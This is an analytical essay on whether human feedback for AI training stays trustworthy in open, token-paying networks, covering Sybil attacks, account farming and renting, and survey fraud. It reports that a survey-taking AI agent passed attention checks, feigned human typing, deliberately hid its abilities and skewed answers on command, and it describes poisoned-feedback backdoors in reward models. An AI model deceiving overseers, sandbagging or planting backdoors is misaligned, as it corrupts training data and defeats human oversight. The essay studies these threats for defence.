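# Can human feedback and oversight survive in open networks that pay anonymous contributors in tokens?

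## What these networks ask of anonymous, paid contributors

Permissionless AI networks are online systems that pay people in cryptocurrency to help build or judge an AI model. Anyone can join, under any number of pseudonyms, without approval or an identity check. Some networks pay people to say which of two chatbot answers they prefer. Others pay for computing work, such as training a shared model on a batch of text, or for grading work that other members submit.

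AI companies buy much the same things, but usually from people and firms whose names they know and whose contracts they can end. In an open network, others may know only a contributor's pseudonym and token balance. Whether the results are trustworthy depends on what contributors send, how they earn their pay, and who can step in when something goes wrong.

### Learning from human feedback

Most people can pick the more tactful of two answers, even though nobody can write down a formula for tact. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such judgments. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces the technique to problems that are similarly hard to specify, and credits it with much of ChatGPT's success. RLHF starts with a language model that engineers have already taught to answer questions, then takes three steps.

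People first make preference comparisons. A rater sees a prompt and two answers to it, and says which answer is better.

Engineers then use those comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. Training pushes the number for the preferred answer above the number for the rejected one. In the standard version, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the gap between two scores r(A) and r(B) gives the probability that a person would prefer answer A:

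P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring answers more likely.

A rater's opinion therefore reaches the finished model indirectly, through the reward model. The reward model generalizes from a limited set of comparisons to prompts no rater saw, and it carries over raters' mistakes and lies in the same way. Even with honest raters, the score is only a proxy for what people want, and Lambert warns that training too hard against it yields answers that score well without being better. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and trains the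 language model on the comparisons themselves, but it still needs those comparisons and doesn't address who made them.

### What tokens and stake add

A token is a unit of digital currency whose ownership is recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly so that no single party can quietly rewrite it. Bittensor is a blockchain built to pay for AI work and similar services. According to Bittensor's *The network*, the work happens outside the blockchain, which records who takes part, measures agreement about who is doing good work, and issues its token, TAO, accordingly. Because the chain relies only on this agreement, payments follow the scores even when the scorers agree on something false.

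Bittensor consists of many separate markets called subnets, and the owner of each subnet decides what counts as work there. Miners are accounts that do the work, and validators are accounts that score the miners. A subnet has 256 places by default. Joining a full subnet costs tokens and pushes out the lowest-ranked account whose initial protection period has ended. The same person can pay to register many accounts. Accounts that look independent but are run by one party are called Sybil accounts.

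Stake means tokens that an account locks up. In Bittensor, the accounts with the most stake behind them receive permits to act as validators, and a validator's stake determines how much its scores count. According to Bittensor's *Glossary*, other token holders can delegate their stake to a validator and share in its earnings. Stake therefore measures the money behind a validator, and a large stake is no evidence that the validator can tell a good answer from a bad one.

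Many blockchains also use stake as a bond, and slashing takes some or all of it away as a penalty. The Ethereum Foundation (2020) wrote that slashing is meant to make attacks prohibitively expensive and to stop lazy participants from skipping their duties. Ethereum's validators check blocks of transactions rather than score AI work, but their narrow slashing rule is a useful comparison. *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties*, a page of Ethereum's documentation, lists three slashable faults, all of which amount to signing contradictory statements, such as two different blocks for the same position in the chain. A lone offender loses a small part of its stake. The penalty grows with the amount of stake slashed at around the same time, and it can reach the whole stake if many offend together.

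This works because the two signatures are the proof. A rater who calls the worse of two answers better has signed only one statement, about a private opinion, and there is no second statement to compare it with. A network can still slash that rater for disagreeing with the majority, but that also punishes honest dissent.

### Four kinds of contribution

Judgments are the most familiar thing these networks buy. Yupp, a consumer site, rewarded people for picking the best of several AI answers. It closed less than a year after launch, according to the newsletter Failory. Networks also pay people to score other contributors' work, as Bittensor does with its validators. The idea dates from the project's beginnings, when *Incentivizing Intelligence*, by Hu, Dawn and Shaabana, proposed a market in which AI systems rank one another and the high-ranking ones gain more weight.

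Model updates are changes to a shared model's weights. A contributor downloads the current model, trains it for a while on some data, and sends back the difference. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 72 billion weights from updates that anyone could submit. In *DICE*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2026) designed such a system for data that cannot leave its owners. In their example, a medical institution wants a model adapted to diagnosis, and the holders of patient records train it on their own machines and send in only the updates.

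Training answers are the newest of the four. The contributor runs the current model on, say, a set of mathematics problems and sends in the solutions, which the project uses for further reinforcement learning.

The damage from a bad contribution depends on its type. A false judgment shifts which outputs the reward model scores highly. A false score sends money and influence to the wrong accounts. A false update goes directly into the model's weights, while a false training answer affects them indirectly, by giving the next round of training the wrong example to imitate or avoid.

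### Why open the door at all

The simplest argument for open networks is that they let people pool resources. Lidin and colleagues point out that the largest models come from organisations that can finance enormous, tightly wired data centres, whereas training over ordinary internet links lets many smaller owners of hardware combine what they have. *Agora* (2026) describes a more ambitious version, in which thousands of consumer devices train a frontier model together and anyone may join and share the result. Practice is still some way from that. Lidin and colleagues expected each participant to bring at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, which are data-centre equipment, so mainly people who already had substantial money or access could take part.

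The same ambition leads these networks to pay contributors. *Go With The Flow* (2025), a study of training on machines that come and go, concedes that energy costs may deter many volunteers from lending a spare computer. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) puts the cost of training the largest models in the hundreds of millions of dollars and argues that collaborations on that scale are infeasible unless contributors can earn the money back. It proposes splitting the model so that no participant can ever take away a full copy, which keeps the income from its use inside the network. The split also means that an outside examiner cannot simply take a copy away.

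Public records also attract contributors. Companies rarely tell users whether their feedback changed anything, and a16z crypto's *Investing in Yupp* makes this complaint with some justification, though its author has a financial stake in the remedy. On a public ledger, contributors can check for themselves that the system credited their work. *MAGNET* (2026), a design for decentralised model-building, treats this as necessary for anyone to take part. Its developers had tested the payment code but had not yet run it on a live public network with hostile participants. More testing would not change the fact that a ledger protects dishonest ratings from later tampering as well as honest ones.

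Another worry is that if a handful of companies run all the capable models, one decision by a company or a government can cut off everybody else. Jones (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI About to Have a Moment?*, a piece in the crypto trade press, bases this argument on an export-control directive that by Jones's account took two leading models offline worldwide in a single evening. The worry would be reasonable even without that episode. But spreading a model across many participants removes a single point of control along with a single point of failure, and losing that control matters if the model turns out to be faulty.

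### What someone else can check

Work is checkable when others can establish whether it is correct by recomputing it, testing it or waiting for an outcome. If a contributor answers that 17 × 24 is 408, anyone can confirm it. Choosing the kinder of two replies is an uncheckable judgment, because no answer key exists. In one of Lambert's examples, a person is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One reply might briskly tell them to practise and stop overthinking, while another acknowledges the stress and suggests a single run-through followed by rest. Most people would probably choose the second as kinder, but a rater who chooses the first may be careless, dishonest or simply someone who likes brisk advice.

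Model training has a similar divide. Preference training handles style and the subtler things people want, while a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, handles tasks where a program can check the answer. The newer method suits an open network much better, because a correct proof is equally good no matter who submits it.

Model updates fall in between. Cryptographic proofs can show that a contributor carried out a given calculation, but Lin and colleagues note that such proofs cannot directly assess the quality of the resulting model. To assess quality, *DICE* has validators measure the model's performance on test data.

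### Three kinds of bad contributor

Suppose a network pays contributors to compare chatbot answers and adds a bonus for agreeing with other raters. One contributor clicks at random to finish more comparisons. A few others agree to always pick the left-hand answer so that they collect the bonus. Another reads every pair carefully and answers honestly, except when the prompt mentions a certain company.

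The random clicker is trying to save effort. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Practical Federated Learning on Blockchain* (2023) uses the word "lazy" for the equivalent in model training, a trainer who seeks the reward by submitting weights produced with less work than training takes. The obvious way to do this is to copy someone else's update. Lin and colleagues observe that a copied update may have a negligible effect on the model, but the network still pays twice for one piece of work. If it counts contributions as confirmations, it also wrongly counts the copy as one.

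The left-hand pickers are gaming the payment rule, which they can do without breaking any rule. On Bittensor's Subnet 9, where miners trained whole language models, the designers gave the whole reward to the miner with the best model. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) reports that this encouraged miners to hoard models.

A rater who wants to change the model may answer carefully with one exception. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) simulated such a rater by altering part of an existing set of comparisons so that a secret word in the prompt reversed which answer counted as better. With a tenth of the data altered (4,253 comparisons), the reward models were about as accurate on ordinary test examples as before, and the fault appeared only when the prompt contained the secret word. The study used a conventional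 feedback pipeline, not a token network, but the result does not depend on how the rater is paid.

A defence that stops one of these people can fail against another. *Reward-Based 1-bit Compressed Federated Distillation on Blockchain* (2021) tested a payment rule on ten simulated workers who labelled images of handwritten digits. In one test some workers guessed at random, and in another some colluded by reporting 0 for every digit they took to be below five and 9 for the rest. Honest workers earned the most in both tests, even when a large share of the others cheated. That is a good result against people who want money, but someone who wants to change the model can accept the lost reward, or can label honestly nearly all the time and lose very little.

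Other defences miss different kinds of cheating. Recomputing a trainer's work catches a trainer who skipped it, but not one who ran exactly the agreed calculation on false data. Testing whether an update improves the model rejects random numbers but accepts a copied update, because it is just as good as the original.

The same contributor may want both to earn rewards and to do harm. *VISTA* (2026) models an adversary who wants to distort the result as much as possible while keeping a good chance of acceptance, since accepted contributions earn the reward. When such a contribution passes the checks, the network pays the adversary for distorting the result.

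### Four tests

Catching bad contributors one type at a time is therefore a poor way to judge a network. It is more useful to put the same questions to every contribution, whatever the motive behind it:

1. Did an independent party do the work? Ten accounts with one owner supply one opinion, and a copied update supplies nothing new.
2. Does the contribution report what that party found or believes? The colluding digit labellers looked at the images and then reported something else.
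3. Is each party's influence bounded? Some dishonesty will get past any check, so it matters how far a single party can move the result.
4. Can someone detect and undo the damage? That takes evidence that something is wrong, an earlier version of the model to return to, and a person or group with the power to restore it.

When work can be checked, the second question is much easier to answer and the first sometimes hardly matters, because a correct answer is correct whoever sent it. When judgments can't be checked, a network has to rely on independence, limits on influence and the ability to make repairs. Those limits depend on knowing which accounts belong to the same person. If a rule caps every account at 1% of the total influence, a person with sixty accounts can still hold 60%.

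## Admitting contributors when one party can open many accounts

Majority votes fail for the same reason as caps on each account. Suppose a network sends each pair of chatbot answers to a panel of five randomly chosen accounts and keeps the majority's choice. A dishonest rater with one account can never win such a vote alone. But if that person opens 150 accounts alongside 100 honest ones, they make up 60% of accounts and hold a majority on about 68% of panels. Larger panels make this worse. On panels of 25, the dishonest accounts hold a majority more than 80% of the time.

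*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) named the problem of one party opening many accounts. The paper proves that, under realistic conditions, an open network can't rule out such attacks without an identity authority, a trusted body that certifies that each account belongs to a different party.

Without an authority, a network can test newcomers itself. The only convincing test is a task that one party couldn't do for two accounts at once, such as solving a hard computing puzzle within a minute. But the network has to make the puzzle easy enough for the honest member with the least computing power. An attacker with ρ times that member's power can then pass as ρ members (rounded down). If that member has an old laptop, someone who rents 500 times its power can get 500 accounts. Even that limit holds only if the network tests everyone simultaneously. Otherwise the attacker can solve the puzzle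 for one account and then use the same machine for the next.

The network can also let existing members vouch for new ones. If admission takes q vouchers, q colluding accounts can admit any number of fake accounts. Douceur shows that even a single weak attacker can get multiple accounts admitted by presenting a different one to each group of q honest members, unless all members test newcomers at the same time. With 1,000 honest members and five vouchers per newcomer, the attacker could get 200 accounts admitted.

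Some networks rely on an authority without naming one. A rule of one account per internet address, for example, depends on the bodies that allocate addresses. Douceur's result concerns what a network can guarantee, but most entry rules aim only to make an attack cost too much to be worthwhile, even if it remains possible.

### Fees, puzzles and stake

An entry fee is the simplest rule for admitting contributors. In *TwoStepDemocracy* (2026), a prototype for decentralised voting, an account becomes valid only once its owner has linked it to a Bitcoin payment. *TwoStepDemocracy* acknowledges that this doesn't show that each account belongs to a different person. An honest newcomer has to pay before earning anything, and a fee that one person barely notices may be a day's wage for another. An attacker has to pay for each account, but will do so if each one earns more than the fee.

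Puzzles require electricity and time instead, which favours whoever has the better hardware. Any such requirement is also easier to meet if one resource can serve several accounts. *Identity Amortization* (2026) studies this gap between what a network nominally requires for each identity and what one more identity actually requires. For computing work, a network can set payments so that splitting one machine among several accounts earns nothing extra, but submitting a preference comparison takes hardly any computing power.

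When influence is proportional to the tokens staked behind an account, a party gains nothing by dividing its tokens among ten accounts. But influence then depends on wealth, and if a few accounts hold most of the stake, as may happen among Bittensor's validators, recruiting thousands of small contributors barely changes the outcome. Honest newcomers and attackers both need capital, and an attacker gets it back unless the network proves a fault and slashes the stake.

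A network can instead require a fixed deposit for each account and give every account one vote. Only people who get caught lose the deposit, so how well it works depends on how often the network catches the right people.

### Reputation and vouching

A network can also make newcomers wait, giving an account little weight until it has, say, three months of good ratings. Honest newcomers then work for months for little reward. An attacker can use a program to age a thousand accounts over the same three months, or buy old accounts instead of waiting. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* describes a shop that sells Gmail accounts from about $1.37 and advertises some that are three months old. A good record also makes an account more useful to a cheat, who can behave well for months and then lie when the stakes are high.

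A network can require existing members to vouch for newcomers. In Duniter, software for currencies that pay each member a basic income, members certify one another. According to *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies* (2025), Duniter limits fake accounts through rules about the shape of the web of certifications, time constraints and a licence. Older defences such as SybilGuard use the similar idea that an attacker can create any number of accounts that vouch for one another but can form only a limited number of ties with honest people. Vouching makes it harder for attackers to get in, but also for honest strangers who know none of the members, and open networks exist partly to let strangers in.

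### Farming token giveaways

Crypto projects have tried history-based rules in airdrops, where a project gives its own tokens to accounts that have used its service. *Airdrops* (Messias, Yaish and Livshits, 2023) cites a total of $4.56 billion given away in 2023. Projects often announce which activity qualifies only after it has taken place, to make it harder to fake. But people can anticipate a giveaway and build up account histories that are likely to qualify, as *Platform Building with Fake Users* (2024) points out.

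One such farmer used more than 20,000 accounts to try to collect the token of ZKsync Era, a network for cheaper Ethereum transactions, so a rule that counted accounts would have treated this one person as more than 20,000 people. Messias and colleagues report that the farmer even set up a fake exchange to give the accounts qualifying activity.

The same study followed the tokens from nine giveaways and found that recipients often sent them to an exchange in their first transfer, including about 66% of the tokens from Lido, 59% of those from 1inch and 48% of those from Optimism. The researchers largely blame farmers, but honest early users may also prefer cash, so these percentages don't show how many accounts were fake. *Trusta’s AI and Machine Learning Framework for Robust Sybil Resistance in Airdrops* gives a more direct figure, attributing 40% of the Aptos tokens deposited at exchanges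 to Sybil accounts. However, Trusta is promoting its own detection system and doesn't name the researchers behind the figure.

A new blockchain account needs a first payment to cover transaction fees, so Trusta's system traces which accounts funded which others and looks for suspicious patterns, such as many accounts with one funder. It then removes accounts from a suspicious group if they behave differently from the rest. One group it flagged had 170 accounts, each with only two transactions, all on the same two dates. Their first funds all came from the exchange Binance, which is weak evidence because many unrelated people buy tokens there. The shared dates are much stronger evidence, though a more careful farmer would have varied them.

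Some projects have also asked users to report fake accounts. When Hop and Optimism did this, some of the accused threatened to make innocent wallets look fake. LayerZero offered farmers 15% of their allocation if they reported themselves. It would have had little reason to make this offer if it had been confident of catching them.

### When extra accounts pay for themselves

The farmer's decision comes down to simple arithmetic. Suppose someone spends F on software and preparation, then opens n accounts. Each costs an entry fee c and earns a reward r, unless the network removes it first, which happens with probability p. A removed account also loses a deposit d, if the network requires one. The expected profit is

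n × [(1 − p) × r − c − p × d] − F

and the number of accounts needed to break even is

n = F / [(1 − p) × r − c − p × d]

If the part in square brackets is zero or negative, no number of accounts will pay.

The table compares several entry rules, starting from invented but plausible figures. Preparation costs $2,000, the reward is $20, and the network removes 30% of the farmer's accounts and mistakenly removes 5% of honest ones. In the second row, the network searches harder and also catches more honest people. The last column excludes the value of the honest newcomer's time.

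| Entry rule | Farmer's expected gain per account | Accounts needed to break even | Honest newcomer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 fee | $9 | 223 | $14 |
| $5 fee; removes 60% of farmed accounts and 10% of honest ones | $3 | 667 | $13 |
| $14 fee | $0 | no number is enough | $5 |
| $5 fee and a $30 deposit | $0 | no number is enough | $12.50 |
| $50 device for each account, but one device can serve ten | $9 | 223 | a loss of $31 |

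The deposit stops the farmer as effectively as the higher fee and costs honest people much less, provided they can find $35. This advantage depends entirely on the network removing farmed accounts rather than honest ones. If both were equally likely to be removed, the honest newcomer would also expect to gain nothing. The device rule is the worst of the five because it drives away honest people and barely inconveniences the farmer.

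This analysis assumes that the attacker wants a profit. With the $14 fee, someone who opens 215 accounts can expect to keep about 150, and the rewards from those cover the fees on all 215. The attacker loses only the $2,000 spent on preparation and can outvote the 100 honest raters in the earlier example.

### Admitting each person once

Proof of personhood aims to show that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account, ideally without revealing who the person is. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, trusted certification is the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks completely. In practice, someone has to check people manually or in person, and the certifier has to discover and revoke lost or stolen identities.

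The largest attempt is World ID, from Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. A device called the Orb scans a person's irises, and they receive a digital credential on their phone. An honest newcomer has to travel to an Orb and hand over biometric data, which they can't change if it leaks. *Точна причина невідома* (InternetUA, 2026) relays a Business Insider report that the Orbs had verified nearly 18 million people by April 2026, less than 2% of the company's original goal of a billion. In October 2026 World made its app available in more than 150 countries, but its "Proof of Human" still requires a visit to an Orb (EconoTimes, *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*).

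World also offers easier checks. Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV, AI agent management role with selfie biometrics* lists a selfie as the lowest level of assurance, an official identity document as the middle one and the Orb as the highest. A network that accepts selfies will attract more contributors but have less information about them. Document checks have their own black market. One of the shops DomainTools found advertises "verified" accounts at payment companies and banks.

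An attacker who can't fake an iris scan can pay a real person for a credential. In 2023, sellers on Chinese social media reportedly offered World credentials from countries such as Cambodia and Kenya, with one alleged price of $30 (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, *Compressed to 0*). In 2026, the crypto investigator ZachXBT again accused the project of creating a black market in verified accounts (EtherWorld, *Worldcoin Faces Fresh Backlash as ZachXBT Exposes Project*). These are allegations and asking prices, so the size of the trade is unclear. Small payments for scans add to the concern about who signs up and why. Brazil's data protection authority banned such payments in February 2025 (Global Voices, *‘I sold my iris; now what?’*, 2025).

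To counter sold and stolen IDs, World uses Face Auth, which compares a new selfie with the image from the original Orb visit (Haig, *Worldcoin Pilots ‘Face Auth’ Account Verification To Prevent Fraud*). In 2026, World redesigned the credential, adding replaceable keys, recovery and a way to confirm that the same person is present throughout a session. These features make an outright sale harder, because the buyer's face won't match. They do much less to prevent rental, because the original owner can take a selfie whenever the renter needs one. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) argues more generally that personhood systems keep their guarantees only to the extent that nobody can resell or share the credential, or have an automated agent produce it.

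### Idena's synchronized tests

A test that only humans can pass requires no scanner or documents. The familiar example is the CAPTCHA, a short puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Solving one takes an honest newcomer a few seconds and is mildly irritating. An attacker can pay people to solve the puzzles, and by 2010 this trade was established enough for researchers to study its economics.

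Idena, a blockchain launched in August 2019, had a much stricter version. It aimed to give each person one account, one vote and one reward. Every one to three weeks, all its members worldwide took a test at the same moment. Each had two minutes to solve six puzzles made by other members. A puzzle showed the same pictures in two orders, only one of which made a coherent story. A newcomer needed an invitation and had to pass four rounds to reach full "human" status.

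Holding the tests simultaneously met one of Douceur's conditions, since a person can't easily take two tests at once. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate, from anecdotes, that a few quick people managed two accounts and a very few managed three. Idena also discouraged people from selling accounts by locking 20% of each account's earnings as stake. Anyone who withdrew the stake destroyed the account's verified status. The seller still knew the secret key, so a buyer had to worry that the seller would withdraw the stake right after the sale. Members who repeatedly missed or failed tests lost their accounts.

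According to the study, the tests kept bots out and the stake discouraged people from selling their accounts, but people began renting them out instead. Organisers recruited real people, paid them in local currency to sit the tests, and kept the secret keys that controlled the accounts. The first signs were groups of accounts that sent their rewards to the same address at the same time. Some organisers used altered versions of Idena's software that hid the keys from the person taking the test. One Russian organiser told the Idena team about finding more than 500 people willing to take part.

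Extra accounts were profitable because the tests had raised the cost of each one from almost nothing to only about a dollar, which was still less than the reward. An account earned roughly $2 to $14 per round for about half an hour's work. At the study's estimates of median hourly income, half an hour of work cost about $0.36 in Indonesia and $1.09 in Russia.

Idena put warnings on the test screens, but they had little effect. In March 2021 it began letting accounts join openly declared pools. A pool could run one computer for all its members and still collect their rewards, but it had only one vote. This revealed many hidden groups but also made them cheaper to run. Between June 2021 and May 2022, the share of accounts that belonged to no pool fell from 62% to 27%, while the share in pools of more than 15 accounts rose from 22% to 61%. The network peaked at 15,778 accounts.

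The researchers examined by hand the 31 pools that had ever held more than 100 accounts. All showed signs that someone else held the members' keys, such as accounts that joined or closed in quick succession and sent their money to the organiser. Transfers between pools showed that some had the same owner, which left 23 separate entities. By May 2022 those 23, less than 0.6% of the network's distinct entities, controlled at least about 40% of accounts and the distribution of about 48% of rewards. Three of them controlled about 19% of accounts and the distribution of about 24% of rewards.

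The evidence for shared control is strong, and "at least" is fair because the researchers left out 84 medium-sized pools with another fifth of the accounts. It is harder to establish how much the participants understood. The blockchain records would look the same if someone knowingly handed over a key to avoid managing it. The researchers infer that most participants didn't understand, partly because they found no advertisements for a service that manages keys and no complaints from its customers. Organisers who ran about 14% of accounts also confirmed that they paid people to take the tests. One organiser in Egypt shared images of children taking part.

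Nikulin founded Idena and, like Berman, holds its tokens. That makes the study's embarrassing findings more believable, but it also calls for more caution about the claim that no bots got through, which the study didn't measure. The claim also covers a period that ended six months before ChatGPT appeared. Idena added noise to the pictures in August 2022 to hinder image recognition, but a two-minute picture puzzle can't be expected to keep out the models of late 2026. Once a program can pass, simultaneous testing also stops working, because a thousand copies of the program can take the test at the same moment.

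### A unique person may have no independent opinion

Even a perfect test would have admitted Idena's hired participants, because each was a different real person. If Idena had paid for preference comparisons, an organiser with 500 keys could have submitted 500 identical opinions between tests, or told the participants what to choose. Proof of personhood can establish that 500 people exist, but whether they judge independently depends on who pays them, who instructs them and who holds their keys.

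Drawing raters at random gives some protection as long as control of the accounts is divided. Idena's largest organiser ran roughly a tenth of all accounts, and a party with that share would have a majority on less than 1% of five-member panels. If all 23 entities, which together held 40% of the accounts, had voted the same way, they would have had a majority on nearly a third of panels. A bonus for agreement could have had the same effect without a conspiracy, by leading them all to follow the same easy rule.

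Idena effectively limited pool organisers' political power by giving each pool one vote. In May 2022, the 27% of accounts outside pools held about 89% of the votes. But organisers had declared their pools to save money, and they seem to have cared more about rewards than votes. Someone who joins a rating network to change a model wants the votes, so they would keep their accounts looking separate.

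## Collecting preference judgments from paid strangers

Much of what researchers know about paid strangers comes from online surveys. Social scientists recruit people through commercial platforms, pay them perhaps a dollar for a few minutes of work, and often know little about them beyond an account number. Like preference comparisons, surveys collect opinions that can't be checked against a correct answer, and careless respondents usually earn as much as careful ones.

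Some survey answers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, were so odd that they seemed to come from bots. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that a researcher named Litman traced them to people abroad who spoke little or no English and wanted the survey money. They swapped tips on social networks, and some bought and sold MTurk worker IDs on Facebook. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, cites the data-quality firm Research Defender's estimate that 31% of raw survey responses are fraudulent, counting all kinds of fraud.

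People who can't follow a question may reveal this when they have to write a sentence. In a preference comparison they only have to click, and they will pick the better answer about half the time by chance.

### Real people, chatbot answers

Some crowd workers use chatbots to do their writing. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, reran an earlier summarising task on MTurk. They recorded workers' keystrokes, used a classifier to detect machine-written text, and estimated from both that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. Chatbots are especially well suited to summarising, and the researchers didn't claim that the rate would hold for other tasks.

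Later figures are in the same range, although they measure different things. Westwood cites a 2024 sample from Prolific, a platform that checks its participants' identity documents, in which 34.3% said they had used AI to answer open-ended survey questions. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. Some of them may only have wanted a translation. Others more obviously used AI, including one whose answer contained "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do".

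Asking people not to use AI helps a little, and so does blocking copy and paste. But Rilla and colleagues cite a later study by Veselovsky's team in which up to 24% of workers used a language model after the researchers explicitly asked them not to.

A rater who consults a chatbot about a preference comparison leaves even less evidence. They can paste in both answers, ask which is better and click accordingly, so the network receives no machine-written text. If many raters ask the same chatbot, their votes amount to little more than one opinion.

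### Programs that take the whole survey

Westwood's own study replaced the human respondent entirely with a program Westwood built around OpenAI's o4-mini model. The program read each survey page, answered as an invented person with a set age, income and home state, and remembered its earlier answers to keep later ones consistent. It also imitated human reading times and mouse movements, and typed its answers key by key, with typos.

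The program took 20 attention checks 300 times each. These are questions meant to catch people who aren't reading, such as an instruction to pick a particular option. It made 10 errors in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%. It also concealed its abilities by declining 97.7% of the time when a survey asked for something few people could do, such as writing FORTRAN code or reciting the US Constitution.

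Another of Westwood's tests matters more for a rating network. The program normally named China as America's main military rival in 86.3% of trials, but it did so in only 11.7% after Westwood added one sentence telling it never to give answers negative toward China. In a similar test with partisan instructions, the program skewed its political opinions but still reported its assigned party membership truthfully, much like a rater who is honest about everything except one company.

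These tests show what such a program can do once it has a link to a survey, but not how many are in use. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that a program on a real platform would also have to get an account, build up a plausible history and avoid checks on its device and behaviour. They add that Westwood withheld the code, so nobody else can test the central claims. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. Their main point is still fair, but it gives little reason for confidence in a permissionless network, which has given up most of the defences they list.

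Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) provide the best estimate of how common these programs are, in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They put 12 detection tests into one survey and gave it to 211 people in person, to several AI agents, and to participants on seven platforms. Five of the tests caught many agents while failing fewer than 2% of the people tested in person. The researchers then counted everyone who failed at least one of those five.

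| Source of participants | Responses | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

The samples are small, and Prolific's 6% isn't statistically distinguishable from the result for people tested in person. Some of the online failures will be humans who pasted text or looked things up. Even so, the gap between Prolific and MTurk is far too large to be chance, which suggests that how a platform admits and monitors workers makes a great difference.

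A preprint funded by Prolific found much lower rates. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific's detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 from MTurk. The study used only participants with high approval ratings, which may partly explain the lower rates. Westwood notes that outsiders can't check the detector because Prolific hasn't released it. Both studies found far higher rates on MTurk than elsewhere.

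The preprint's lead author, Andrew Gordon, thinks the flagged answers came mostly from old-fashioned scripts, because the answers were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension. When the researchers gave the same survey to chatbots, they scored higher than humans on nearly every measure of quality. A network that rewards its most consistent and attentive raters may therefore pay its largest bonuses to chatbots.

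### Fraud at a company that checks its workers

Scale AI supplies human-made training data to large AI companies and signs up its workers by name. In 2025 Inc magazine published an investigation of Scale's work for Google, based on internal documents and interviews with former contractors. According to Landymore's account in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, a programme meant to employ experts received a large amount of spam between March 2023 and April 2024. The documents mention gibberish, false information and reasoning written by GPT.

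Former Scale AI contractors told Inc that many spammers got paid, and that some whom the company had caught came back by disguising their location. One former manager said nobody verified the degrees clients had asked for, and that another team once handed the manager's group 800 spammers, who spammed every task. Scale AI called the story inaccurate and said it removed spam before anything reached customers. Both accounts could be true, since the contractors were describing the work that came in and the company was describing what it delivered. Nobody has published figures for how much spam came in or how much reached customers.

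Outlier, a Scale AI platform, has since added identity checks to its sign-up, but AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found people trading accounts that had passed them. One reporter posed as a Spanish resident, and a contact with a Kenyan phone number offered to open an Outlier account using the reporter's phone and identity card. The contact claimed to prepare ten false accounts a day. Another reporter advertised for someone to do the work on an existing account for 40% of the pay. Several people replied, including one who said an account owner in Canada already paid 50%.

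The sellers' claims deserve some suspicion, since one seller took $100 from the reporters and never delivered an account. Outlier said that every contributor must pass an identity check and that it investigates and closes suspicious accounts. One organiser in the account trade complained that Outlier had blocked 40 accounts, which gives some support to Outlier's statement.

In principle, a company like this can at least keep its quality checks secret. But Scale AI had left confidential training materials in Google Docs that anyone could open and, in some cases, edit, according to a Business Insider report summarised in *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025).

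### Yupp, Sahara AI and Sapien

Yupp, which paid people to choose between AI answers, had over 1.3 million users when it closed. At its launch in June 2025, co-founder Pankaj Gupta said that one user's feedback might be unreliable, but that feedback from millions would add up to a strong signal (SiliconANGLE, *Yupp launches with $33M to build crypto-incentivized AI evaluation platform*, 2025).

That is true of some errors. Suppose 70% of honest users prefer answer A to answer B, and 30% of all users click at random. A still wins, with 64% of the votes. But if that 30% all vote for B, A gets 49% and loses, and adding more users in the same proportions won't change this. A much smaller group can change the result of a close race. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 biased respondents could have reversed the leader in national polls of about 1,600 people each before the 2024 US election.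 Close races on Yupp's public leaderboard of AI models would have been vulnerable in the same way.

Yupp said that better feedback earned more credits. A reporter for Tom's Guide's *This AI chatbot pays per prompt* found the rewards close to random, but noticed that ticking more reasons for a choice seemed to earn more. If so, users would earn the most by ticking every reason. The reporter made $6 in about half an hour. Yupp capped each user's earnings at $50 a month, which gave people a reason to open a second account.

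When Yupp announced its closure in March 2026, Gupta blamed a failure to find strong product-market fit, not fraud (Telecom Live's *A16z-backed Yupp AI shuts down operations; here is why*). Failory adds that AI companies had begun spending on experts, including people with PhDs, instead of on the opinions of ordinary users. There is no public independent audit of Yupp's ratings, and their quality can't be inferred from the company's closure or from the fact that it had paying customers.

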